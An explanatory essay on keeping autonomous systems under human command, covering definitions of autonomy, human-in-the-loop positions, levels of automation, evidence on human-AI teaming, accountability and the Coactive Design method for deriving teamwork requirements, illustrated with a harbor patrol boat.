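# Keeping autonomous systems under human command, and specifying how they team with people

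## What autonomy, command and teaming mean

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them while nobody works its controls. An uncrewed boat patrolling a harbor is a simple example. Its operator, the person who commands or supervises it while it runs, sits on shore and gives it one order in the evening, to patrol the inner harbor until six. The boat plots a route, steers it, slows for a ferry and points its camera at a drifting dinghy. At two in the morning, the operator orders it to break off and look at the fuel dock. This new order is an override, a command that stops or replaces what the machine is doing, or takes control from it.

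The order may never arrive, because radio contact between operator and machine can fail. Engineers call this a lost link. The boat then needs a safe state, a condition it can enter and stay in without causing harm. A boat that stops its engine in mid-channel may drift into the path of the ferry, so a better safe state might be to hold position away from the traffic.

Many people who build, buy and regulate autonomous machines hold that these machines must still accept direction from people and work with them. Putting that into practice means writing requirements, which are testable statements of what a system shall do, such as "The boat shall turn toward the new position within ten seconds of receiving an override." A statement like "The boat shall remain under human command" is too vague to be a requirement, and much of the vagueness comes from the field's vocabulary, starting with the word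 "autonomy".

### Two senses of autonomy

*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) traces two senses of "autonomy" to ordinary speech. The first is self-sufficiency, the ability to do without help, as when the French call a person who can live independently *autonome*. The second is self-direction, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. The harbor boat's self-sufficiency is how much of the patrol it can manage alone in fog, after dark, or with the ferry running late. Its self-direction is what it may choose for itself, such as the order in which it visits the piers or whether it leaves the route to follow the dinghy.

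A machine's ability to act alone can differ from the freedom it is given to do so. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that the early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them. A failure would have been too great a loss, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. A harbor authority does the same if its boat could patrol all night by itself but the operator must approve every leg of the route. The opposite mistake, over-trust, gives a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant, such as letting a boat pick its own course through fog when its radar misses kayaks.

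A single design can be autonomous in one sense and not in the other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes a computer that finds the options for an action, selects one, carries it out and reports the result, but takes each step only when a person requests or approves it. This computer is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it does all the work, but has no autonomy in the sense of self-direction.

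In both senses, a machine is also autonomous only with respect to a task. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. The designers built the cars to be fully autonomous over the contest course, but the same cars might be far from autonomous at going to the store for groceries. Some entries could follow a road but could not cope with traffic, and even those were fully autonomous if the task was only to follow an empty road. Nearly any machine is autonomous if its task is narrow enough, as Bradshaw and colleagues note of the thermostat. The harbor boat might be self-sufficient on a quiet night but not during a regatta.

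Official definitions of autonomy use different senses of the word. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel to the US Department of Defense, defines autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". A draft robotics vocabulary from ISO, the international standards body, describes self-sufficiency: the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The AI vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted in *autonomous systems*, an entry from the German digitalization research institute bidt, requires a strong form of self-direction. It reserves the word for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The harbor boat meets the robotics definition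 whenever it finishes its patrol unaided, but it doesn't meet the AI definition unless it can decide to stop patrolling and do something else. A buyer who specifies only "an autonomous patrol boat" could get either kind of machine.

### Remote control, supervision and the loop

The oldest way to command a machine from afar is teleoperation, in which a person directs each movement. To steer a boat this way, for example, the operator uses a joystick while watching the boat's camera feed. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues observe in *Coactive Design* (2010) that people often picture full teleoperation and full autonomy as the two ends of a spectrum, with researchers looking for the best point between them.

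Supervisory control lies in that middle ground. A person sets tasks for one or more machines, watches them and steps in when needed. The idea goes back to work on underwater vehicles by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, reported in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They thought a completely autonomous undersea robot was beyond the devices and understanding of their day, so they looked for ways to get part of the benefit of autonomy by having a computer do some of the work and a person do the rest.

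A text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, divides supervision into six functions, all of which occur in one night at the harbor. The operator plans the patrol, programs it into the boat and monitors the run. When the boat halts beside a buoy for no obvious reason, the operator has to diagnose the problem and perhaps intervene, and should then learn from the experience by changing the plan for the following night. The operator can also switch modes during the patrol, taking the joystick for the tight turn at the fuel dock and handing back the steering afterwards.

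Policy documents more often describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop", meaning a decision-making process. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the term in a 1965 review for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Most writers now use three positions, which Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines for weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does so without any human input or interaction.

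The same positions apply to the harbor boat, although it carries no weapon. Suppose its software flags the dinghy as suspicious. If the boat waits for the operator's approval before following, the operator is in the loop. If it follows at once and continues unless the operator calls it back, the operator is on the loop. If nobody can call it back, the operator is out of the loop.

A person on the loop can have very little control. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous, even if it is designed to have a person on the loop, when supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. It also quotes an account of the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, in which the operator has half a second to override the system. An operator who supervises the boat through a video feed that freezes for a minute at a time can also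 miss the chance to intervene.

A person's position also depends on which decision the loop contains. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including steering, but on the loop if it covers only speed and distance, which the driver merely monitors. People disagree even about plain cases. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that fly with a piloted fighter, whose pilot "calls plays" for them, and DiNapoli asks whether calling the play puts the pilot in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. By that standard, the harbor operator who says "patrol until six" and goes home is out of the loop, even though the operator ordered the whole patrol.

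DiNapoli concludes that the US Department of Defense should stop judging AI by these terms. They can still be useful if whoever uses them specifies which decision each term applies to. For example, a person might be in the loop for the decision to follow a vessel and on the loop for the choice of route.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a scale of ten levels. Johnson and colleagues reproduce later writers' condensed version in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The scale starts with work that a person does entirely by hand. At level 5, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. For example, the boat proposes to pass behind the ferry and waits for approval. At level 6, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action before carrying it out, so the boat passes behind the ferry unless the person objects within ten seconds.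 At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale, but an operator's silence counts as refusal at level 5 and as consent at level 6. If the link drops just after the boat sends a proposal to turn, a level 5 boat stays on its old course and a level 6 boat turns. The safer outcome depends on where the ferry is.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", so a whole boat has no level. In one night, a boat might avoid collisions at level 10, because no operator could react in time, and follow suspicious vessels at level 5. The Defense Science Board also notes that a system can be at more than one level at any stage of a mission, which is one of its reasons for considering the levels a poor guide for designers. The levels are still a convenient shorthand for who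 makes a particular decision.

### Three claims about human command

The statement that autonomous machines must stay under human command can mean that a machine must be able to receive commands, that it must work with people as a member of a team, or that a person must have the last word. Writers often move between these claims without saying so. Bradshaw and colleagues make a version of all three while discussing a single myth. They warn of a machine that cannot respond to human direction when something goes wrong, say that a "team player" must be able to observe, understand and predict others, and hold that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines.

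Receiving commands is a capacity of the machine. An autonomous boat has this capacity if an order can reach it and change what it does. An engineer can test this in an afternoon with a radio and open water.

Teamwork belongs to the relationship between the boat and the people around it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), a longer paper with the same main title as the 2010 one, describes that relationship as interdependence, meaning the complementary relationships through which team members manage what they need, or could use, from each other. The boat needs someone to tell it about the closed pier. The operator could manage without a message that the boat is running twenty minutes late, but having one helps.

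Three properties make such relationships workable, and each runs in both directions. Observability is how well each member can see the task-relevant state and knowledge of the others. For example, the operator can see the boat's position and battery charge, and the boat can register that the operator is busy with another vessel. Predictability is how well each member can foresee what the others will do, which lets the operator rely on the boat being at the north pier by three. Directability is how well each member can direct or influence the others and be directed by them. Johnson and colleagues include orders, suggestions, and even warnings expected to change what the other does.

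The claim that a person must have the last word normally means that a person can overrule the machine while it is operating. A weaker condition is that machines act only on authority that people have given them. A boat that has lost its communications link still meets the weaker condition, because somebody gave it authority before it left the dock, but nobody can overrule it while the link is down.

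The boat can easily satisfy any one of these claims and break the other two. Suppose it accepts "go to", "hold" and "return" over the radio but sends nothing back. It can receive commands, but it is a bad teammate because the operator does not know where it is and cannot guess what it will do next. Suppose also that its program checks every order against the patrol schedule and drops the ones that do not fit. Then the program has final control over what the boat does, even though most orders get through.

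A boat could instead work well beside a crewed police launch and take no orders from anyone. It broadcasts its position and intended track, covers the north side of the harbor when the launch goes south, and keeps clear of the pier when the launch crew report a swimmer there. The crew can predict what the boat will do and influence it by sending it information. But it has no channel for commands, and its own rules determine how it responds to a warning, so nobody aboard the launch or on shore can overrule it.

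A person can also have the final say over a boat that neither takes orders nor cooperates. For example, a cheap boat with no radio might follow a route stored on a memory card, without adjusting to anyone else's plans. The harbor master can still stop it by sending a crew from the pier in a fast launch to pull out its battery lead, though this may take a quarter of an hour.

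## The argument that every autonomous system must work with people

In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that a highly autonomous system, such as a boat that can patrol a harbor all night without help, needs to work well with people more than a simpler one does. Matthew Johnson also led the work on coactive design, and Alonso Vera headed the NASA division that studies how people and complex systems fit together. They argue that AI will reach its full potential only if it has enough "teaming intelligence", by which they mean the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. Musicians need a similar ability to play a duet, because each has to keep track of the other even if the notes are the same as in a solo.

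### Why removing people does not remove the work

Johnson and Vera begin with the work people do around machines that already run largely by themselves. People set the goals and parameters, watch for anything abnormal, and act as backup when the automation fails. Airliners can fly most of a route without assistance, and some can land themselves, but pilots still finalize the flight plan, handle the takeoff, taxi to and from the runway, decide whether an automatic landing is appropriate, and talk to air traffic control throughout. A harbor authority that takes the crew off a patrol boat still needs someone to decide where it goes, notice when salt has crusted over the camera, and retrieve the boat when the engine fails.

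They then reject the idea that a machine can simply take a person's place. They quote Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who in 2002 described a belief that designers can replace people with machines and preserve the basic system while improving it on some measure, such as workload or errors. This is the substitution myth, one of the seven myths on Bradshaw and colleagues' list. In practice, part of the old job disappears and new jobs appear. Once the boat has no crew, someone has to watch a video feed, keep the radio link working and maintain the software. Other duties, like throwing a line to a swimmer, may lapse because nobody wrote them down.

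Their last premise is that working with machines gets harder as the machines become more capable. Pilots typically need longer training to qualify on an advanced airliner than on its predecessors. A boat that chooses its course based on traffic, weather and suspicious behavior may patrol better than one that follows a fixed line, but its operator will more often wonder why it has turned. Johnson and Vera conclude that a machine's teaming ability has to grow along with its other abilities.

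The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. A boat could become harder to understand yet need its operator much less often, say once a month instead of once an hour. The operator might well prefer that boat to the simple one. So the argument depends on evidence about how much human work capable machines require.

### Evidence from defense, aviation and a vacuum cleaner

Some of that evidence comes from the US military. Johnson and Vera report that its investment in autonomy raised operating costs instead of lowering them. They name this effect after *The autonomy paradox* (2011), an Armed Forces Journal article by Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone. The article focuses more on staffing than cost, and argues that systems meant to reduce the need for operators require more manpower to support them. An uncrewed aircraft, for example, needs several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence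 analysts on the ground. The article gives no figures for staffing or cost, so it can't show how large the increase was or how much of it autonomy caused.

According to the Defense Science Board, it was not unusual in 2012 for 170 people to support one combat air patrol by uncrewed aircraft. The Board attributed this to demand beyond what the system was designed for. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but commanders came to want 85, around the clock and with wider sensor coverage, so some of the labor went into unplanned surveillance. The Board also estimated that automating takeoff and landing could cut the cost of operating the Predator drone by 30%, and it expected good design to let one person run several vehicles. These estimates support Johnson and Vera's complaint about design, but they also mean that more autonomy can save labor.

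Johnson and Vera describe one military program in more detail, the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which was meant to more or less sail itself so that a small crew could concentrate on the mission. The crew shrank to about 55 sailors, roughly a third of a frigate's. But those sailors needed 18 months of training instead of six, their average age was 30 instead of 21, and the ship had no jobs for the most junior ranks. The ship also achieved only about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so each sailor accomplished about as much as a sailor on a frigate, after three times the training. Johnson and Vera blame requirements that left the crew out of the system. They concede that they have no data on how much effort the designers put into teaming, and only presume that it was small.

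Their figure from aviation is second-hand and harder to interpret. They cite a 2013 study by the Flight Deck Automation Working Group, in which commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. They add that if even one in ten thousand of those situations could have become an accident, there would be airplane accidents every day. That works out to one accident for every 50,000 flights. But the "one in ten thousand" is a supposition, and the pilots were describing their own work. The designers of their aircraft also counted on pilots to catch problems, and Johnson and Vera themselves say that accidents often arise when pilots cannot resolve a teaming problem with the automation. The figure is good evidence that today's airliners need pilots, but much weaker evidence that an aircraft designed from the start to fly without pilots would need them.

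Johnson and Vera use the Roomba as an example of a machine whose makers aimed at full automation and ended up adding teamwork. The original robot vacuum bumped around a room at random. The later 980 model builds a map, plans a route, and returns to its charger when the battery runs low, then resumes where it left off. Its app shows the owner which areas it has cleaned and reports when it has finished (observability). The owner can also see how long a job will take (predictability) and schedule the next one (directability). Johnson and Vera point out that these features depended on a new cleaning algorithm, since a robot that moves at random has no map to share.

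The Roomba example shows that people like these features, but not that the machine needs them, since the original cleaned floors without an app. Under Johnson and Vera's own distinction, the vacuum's need for someone to empty its bin is required interdependence, while a message that it has finished is opportunistic, because it is useful but not necessary. An argument that every autonomous system *must* work with people needs cases of required interdependence.

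In 2002, NASA's Ames Research Center fielded a program to plan the Mars Exploration Rovers' daily activities. Engineers entered the day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a "Plan All" button. The program returned the plan that fitted in the most science, but it also moved everything around, so the engineers struggled to check or change the plan. They called the program "the blender", and the mission nearly dropped it before the rovers landed.

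The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction watched them work and decided that pinning would not fix the underlying problem. The engineers needed a planner that changed their choices as little as possible, and the AI team wrote an algorithm that did this while still optimizing the plan. Planning became much faster than anyone had anticipated, and NASA used the system for later Mars missions and the International Space Station. The planner had been excellent as an optimizer, but it was close to useless until its designers changed the algorithm to suit the people using it.

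### Whether anyone had neglected teamwork

Johnson and Vera had presented teaming as a subject that the AI community had not yet given significant attention. Philip Cohen, Barbara Grosz, Candace Sidner and Liz Sonenberg objected in *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter to *AI Magazine*, which had published the article. They welcomed the article but wrote that they and many others had been making its case for three decades. Their reading list of theories and working models went back to 1988 and included Grosz's presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which the magazine had printed in 1996.

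Johnson and Vera replied that they had not claimed the research was new. Their point was about deployed systems, whose engineers, they felt, still largely ignored it. They were restating an old position for "those who still do not get it".

Nobody in this exchange disputed that machines should be good teammates. The letter settles whether research has neglected teaming, but Johnson and Vera had offered only examples of neglect in practice, not a survey. The long history also raises a difficulty that neither side addressed. If teaming were essential to success, companies that ignored it for thirty years should have done worse in the market. Johnson and Vera believed they had an example of one that did.

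### Driverless taxis

That company was Google, whose self-driving car project became Waymo. Google decided early to eliminate the driver, which Johnson and Vera saw as treating the people in the car as inert passengers. Tesla began with an ordinary car and added more and more help for its driver. A Tesla driver could set how far to stay behind other cars and influence when the car changed lanes, and got a warning for taking both hands off the wheel. Johnson and Vera found it most significant that, in 2019, Tesla's cars had been on sale for years while Waymo's were still not a commercial product. They also compared how often safety drivers had to prevent an accident with how often people have accidents that cause injuries, and calculated that self-driving cars were performing 10 to 100 times worse than human drivers.

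By late 2026, the positions had reversed. Waymo was operating in 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). In California alone, its cars completed more than 1.5 million driverless rides in September, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Tesla's robotaxis in California still had safety drivers behind the wheel (Understanding Robots, *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*).

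Waymo's safety record had changed just as much. The company reported 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds per mile. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, cautions that the comparison includes human drivers who behave very badly, and that many safety experts would prefer a higher standard.

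People still help these cars from a distance. A Waymo car that cannot interpret a scene, such as a lane half blocked by a truck, can send a question to a remote worker. The worker looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path, while the car's own software keeps driving. This is closer to advice than to teleoperation. Other people charge, clean and repair the fleet. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research suggesting that such services redistribute a driver's work across other roles, much as Johnson and Vera would have predicted.

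Some of that work has fallen to people who were not hired to do it. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who dozed off on the way home from a birthday party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was OK. A cab driver could have turned around and spoken to him, because a cab driver's job included checking on silent passengers as well as driving.

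The cars must also deal with people outside them. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market but continued testing with trained specialists at the wheel. The patrol officers were giving directions that any human driver would have understood. Even a car that steers perfectly lacks directability if it cannot take such directions.

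Johnson and Vera were therefore wrong to read Tesla's early lead as evidence for teaming. A company that designed its cars to run without a driver built the larger driverless business, and its cars have a better injury record than human drivers. Their point about substitution has held up better, because much of the teaming has moved from the driver to remote staff, passengers, police officers and road crews.

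This defense makes the argument impossible to disprove if it counts any contact between a machine and a person as teaming. A testable version would predict that results get worse as people do less of the work. Waymo removed the safety drivers from its taxis and still reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same streets, which counts against that version. The freeway incidents support a more modest version, that a capable machine may need less help from people overall but still has to cope with the people it meets.

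### Measuring people and AI together

Johnson and Vera expect that a well-designed combination of people and AI will outperform either alone. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested such combinations many times, usually by giving people an AI's advice on a task and letting them decide whether and how to use it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together, which yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes, across the experiments.

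They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group scored half a standard deviation higher on average. They compared each combination of people and AI with two baselines. The first was people alone, to see whether the AI helped them. The second was whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and they call it synergy when a combination beats this baseline.

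| Combination compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

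AI advice helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average than the better of the two alone, but this result is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

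Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate, and the combination scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

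Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. It includes 420 papers, almost none of them from the earlier set, and AI agents did most of the reviewing. The pattern was the same. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better partner by 0.35 in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone. The same team ran this replication and checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so an outside replication would be stronger evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that, in the original data, the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect in either direction.

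The most substantial reply is about how researchers run these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. When people had explanations from the AI but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by an effect size of 0.31. When people had both, the pair did better by 0.30, though this estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes and its margin of error includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

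The reply fits Johnson and Vera's account of trust, in which people learn how far to rely on a teammate by observing and predicting it. Someone who never learns the outcome has little to observe. A harbor operator who hears the next morning that a suspicious dinghy was only adrift can better judge the boat's next warning.

The 2026 results were better where people and AI divided the work into separate subtasks, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show a clear effect. Most of the evidence is thus about a person reviewing an AI's answer, which is more like approving the boat's judgment of a dinghy than supervising the boat for a night. The 2024 analysis also excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, which are the tasks where a team is most obviously worth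 having. Still, the experiments rule out the assumption that adding a person to a capable system will improve its results.

### Someone has to answer for the machine

Suppose a harbor authority found that its autonomous boat identified suspicious vessels more accurately when no operator reviewed its judgments. Johnson and Vera's argument concerns only effectiveness, so it would favor stopping the reviews. The authority might keep them anyway, because someone will have to be accountable if the boat chases a fishing family onto the rocks.

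This argument from accountability begins with the claim that a machine cannot bear responsibility, so a person or an organization must. The article in Armed Forces Journal states that commanders can leave decisions to a machine but cannot escape responsibility for its actions. The second premise is that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not affect, so whoever answers for the machine must be able to direct it.

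However, people can direct a machine without controlling it minute by minute. The harbor authority can choose the patrol area, test the boat before launch, limit its speed and withdraw it after an accident. When California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, the state directed a whole fleet without driving any of the cars, and Waymo answered for the fleet's conduct by losing business. Live supervision can even weaken accountability. An operator with half a second to intervene will take the blame for decisions that nobody could have reviewed in that time, while the people who chose the design escape it.

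In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board told commanders that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree" and that fully autonomous systems do not exist, any more than fully autonomous soldiers do. The Board thought the military was using autonomy too little, partly because some leaders imagined computers taking uncontrolled action, and it wanted to reassure them.

"To some degree" also covers a wide range of supervision. The same report describes underwater vehicles that collect data throughout a mission but can deliver it only after they are recovered, and says the physical limits on communication at sea essentially force such vehicles to be more autonomous. People supervise these vehicles by planning their missions and inspecting the results, but may be unable to contact them in between. The Board was describing the US military's systems in 2012, and its sentence does not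 establish that every autonomous machine must have an operator who can intervene while it runs.

The effectiveness argument supports making machines good teammates and letting people command them wherever that improves the work. It does not support giving people the final decision when the machine's judgment is better. The accountability argument does, at least over whether and where a machine operates, and it also supports giving people a way to stop the machine where they could do so in time. Whether the machine should ever refuse such an order is a separate dispute. Giving people the final decision can lead to worse results, as with the fake hotel reviews, where it lowered accuracy by four percentage points.

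Accountability does not require much teamwork either. Even the boat that takes orders over the radio and sends nothing back could meet the requirement if it kept a complete log that its owner could use to explain what it did.

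## Working out requirements from how people and machines depend on each other

A log can help settle who was to blame after an accident, but a harbor authority may also want its boat and operator to work well together. An engineer can't build or test a requirement like "The boat shall be a good teammate," so the authority has to decide what the boat must report, when it must ask for help and which instructions it must accept.

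In a 2014 paper, Johnson and colleagues set out Coactive Design, a procedure for getting from the general idea to detailed requirements. They complain that research on teamwork had mostly produced lists of good qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication, which engineers struggled to turn into control algorithms or screens. Engineers usually divided a job into tasks and assigned each one to a person or a machine. That approach ignores coordination, because it treats each task as if one party could do it without affecting the other. Coactive Design also begins by dividing the job into tasks, but the designer then works out how the person and the machine could help each other with each task.

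### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

In this procedure, capacity means everything an individual needs to perform an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources. A robot that fetches a soda needs to plan a path and open the refrigerator, but it also needs to know where the refrigerator is and have enough battery charge. If someone wants the soda within 30 seconds, a robot that takes longer lacks the capacity even though it has all the skills.

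Dependence exists when a person or machine lacks a capacity that the activity requires in a given context. For example, a boat whose radar misses kayaks is dependent when kayaks are out on a summer afternoon, but not when the harbor is empty on a winter night. Its dependence comes from its own capacities and its surroundings, whether or not anyone is available to help.

Interdependence involves the rest of the team and consists of relationships that must be complementary. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a cargo car needs an engine to pull it, the engine needs the car to hold the cargo, and the coupling has to fit both. The car and engine are interdependent only while they share a job. If nobody wanted cargo moved, the engine could leave without the car. A relationship can arise from a rule as well as from a missing ability. The harbor boat may be able to enter a restricted dock and still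 need the operator's permission.

Some of these relationships are required, or "hard", while others, like the Roomba's message that it has finished, are only opportunistic, or "soft". Telling a colleague that it has started to rain is soft, and so is offering to pick up a prescription on the way past the drugstore. Johnson and colleagues say that, in their experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle soft relationships, though they don't present this as a measured result. This explains why their method doesn't look only for things the machine can't do, since a designer who did that would find the hard relationships but miss the soft ones.

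### The interdependence analysis table

The designer finds both kinds by filling in an interdependence analysis table. The left-hand columns break the job into tasks and smaller steps, as in an ordinary task analysis, and list the capacities each step needs. The remaining columns list possible ways to share the work, each with one team member as the performer and the others as supporters. The designer then gives every member a color for every capacity.

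| Color | In a performer column | In a supporter column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it all alone | Help could improve efficiency |
| Yellow | Can do it all alone, but with less than perfect reliability | Help could improve reliability |
| Orange | Can contribute but needs help | Help is essential |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The same color means different things in the performer and supporter columns. A supporter's color describes how much its help could add, not whether it could do the step itself. A robot that sometimes fails to recognize a coffee mug is a yellow performer, and a person who can point out the mug is a yellow supporter, even though that person could recognize mugs reliably without help.

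Suppose the harbor boat has to investigate a drifting dinghy. With the boat performing and the operator supporting, part of the table might look like this:

| Step | Capacity needed | Boat performs | Operator supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dinghy | Plan a route through traffic | Green | Green |
| Ride out the ferry's wake | Correct the steering within a fraction of a second | Green | Red |
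| Check for people | Recognize someone lying in the bottom of a dinghy | Yellow | Yellow |
| Find the owner | Read the hull number and look it up | Orange | Orange |

The boat can plan its own route, but the operator might know a quicker one. Nobody on shore can correct the steering in time, so the engineers have to make it dependable. The boat sometimes mistakes a sleeping person for a tarpaulin, but the operator can check the picture. To find the owner, the boat reads the number and the operator looks it up in a register that the boat can't access.

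A full table also covers the case where the operator is the performer, steering by joystick while the boat warns of obstacles. The designer then looks for members who lack a capacity that another has, members whose reliability another could improve, and overlaps that could save time. A yellow performer next to a red supporter deserves particular attention, because nobody can help when that performer fails. The table lays out the relationships that could be supported, and the designer chooses among them.

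### A robot unsure about an obstacle

Johnson and colleagues use an example from Fong's 2001 thesis on "collaborative control" to show how a choice becomes a set of requirements. Fong's robot drove itself but could ask a person for help with what it saw ("Are these rocks?") or what to do about it ("Can I drive through?"). The help was opportunistic, because the robot made the decision itself if the person took too long to answer.

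The robot could avoid obstacles, but it was not completely reliable at judging whether one was passable. It gets yellow as performer for that capacity, and the person gets yellow as supporter. Suppose the designer decides to support this relationship. The person can't judge an obstacle without seeing it, the judgment is useless unless it changes what the robot does, and the person has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it drives on. Written as requirements, these needs might read:

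- **Observability:** When the robot cannot determine whether an obstacle is passable, it shall show the obstacle to the person.
- **Predictability:** The robot shall request the person's judgment before proceeding.
- **Directability:** The robot shall drive through the obstacle or avoid it according to the person's answer.

An engineer would still have to add numbers to these requirements before anyone could test them, such as how uncertain the robot must be before it asks and how soon the picture must arrive. Those numbers have to come from trials or knowledge of the job, because the analysis supplies only the subject of each requirement.

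The next stage is to choose a mechanism that meets the requirements. Fong used a handheld computer that displayed an image of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question. Johnson and colleagues' main test throughout is whether a design is sufficient. They judge that this one is, and note that other designs could also work. They warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, so a designer should not make everything visible by default.

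Any mechanism can create new dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but it also creates a new need, because the person must now have a way to tell the dog where to go.

Fong's handheld computer could likewise create new requirements. Because the robot goes ahead if it gets no answer, the person needs to know how much time is left, which is a predictability requirement. A still image may not show how deep a puddle is, so the person may need to request another view, which is a directability requirement. It would also help if the robot could detect that the person had put the device down, which is a requirement that the person be observable to the robot. The last stage of Coactive Design is therefore to check each mechanism against the whole table and repeat the procedure if any relationship has changed.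 Johnson's team learned the value of this check when it automated a robot's grasp of a hose and found that the operator could no longer verify the grip.

In Fong's model, only the person helped, by making up for the robot's shortcomings. Johnson and colleagues extended the model so that the machine can also help the person, and either can help with any part of the work, including sensing and physical action. For example, a patrol boat can help its operator by alerting them to an unread message from the coast guard.

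### The ten challenges behind the three properties

In 2004, Gary Klein and four colleagues, two of whom later helped develop Coactive Design, published ten challenges for making automation a team player. Johnson and colleagues match eight of these challenges to their three properties of observability, predictability and directability.

Observability covers the challenges of revealing one's status and intentions, interpreting others' signals, and managing attention so that signals are noticed. Predictability covers being mutually predictable, having adequate models of one's teammates, and agreeing to work together. Directability covers the challenge of the same name, which in 2004 concerned only whether machines could take direction, and the challenge of negotiating goals, which applies to both people and machines.

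When members of a team agree to work together, they expect anyone who drops out to tell the others. A boat that has lost its radio link can't do that. The designer has to decide beforehand what the boat will do when the link fails, so that the operator can interpret the loss of contact.

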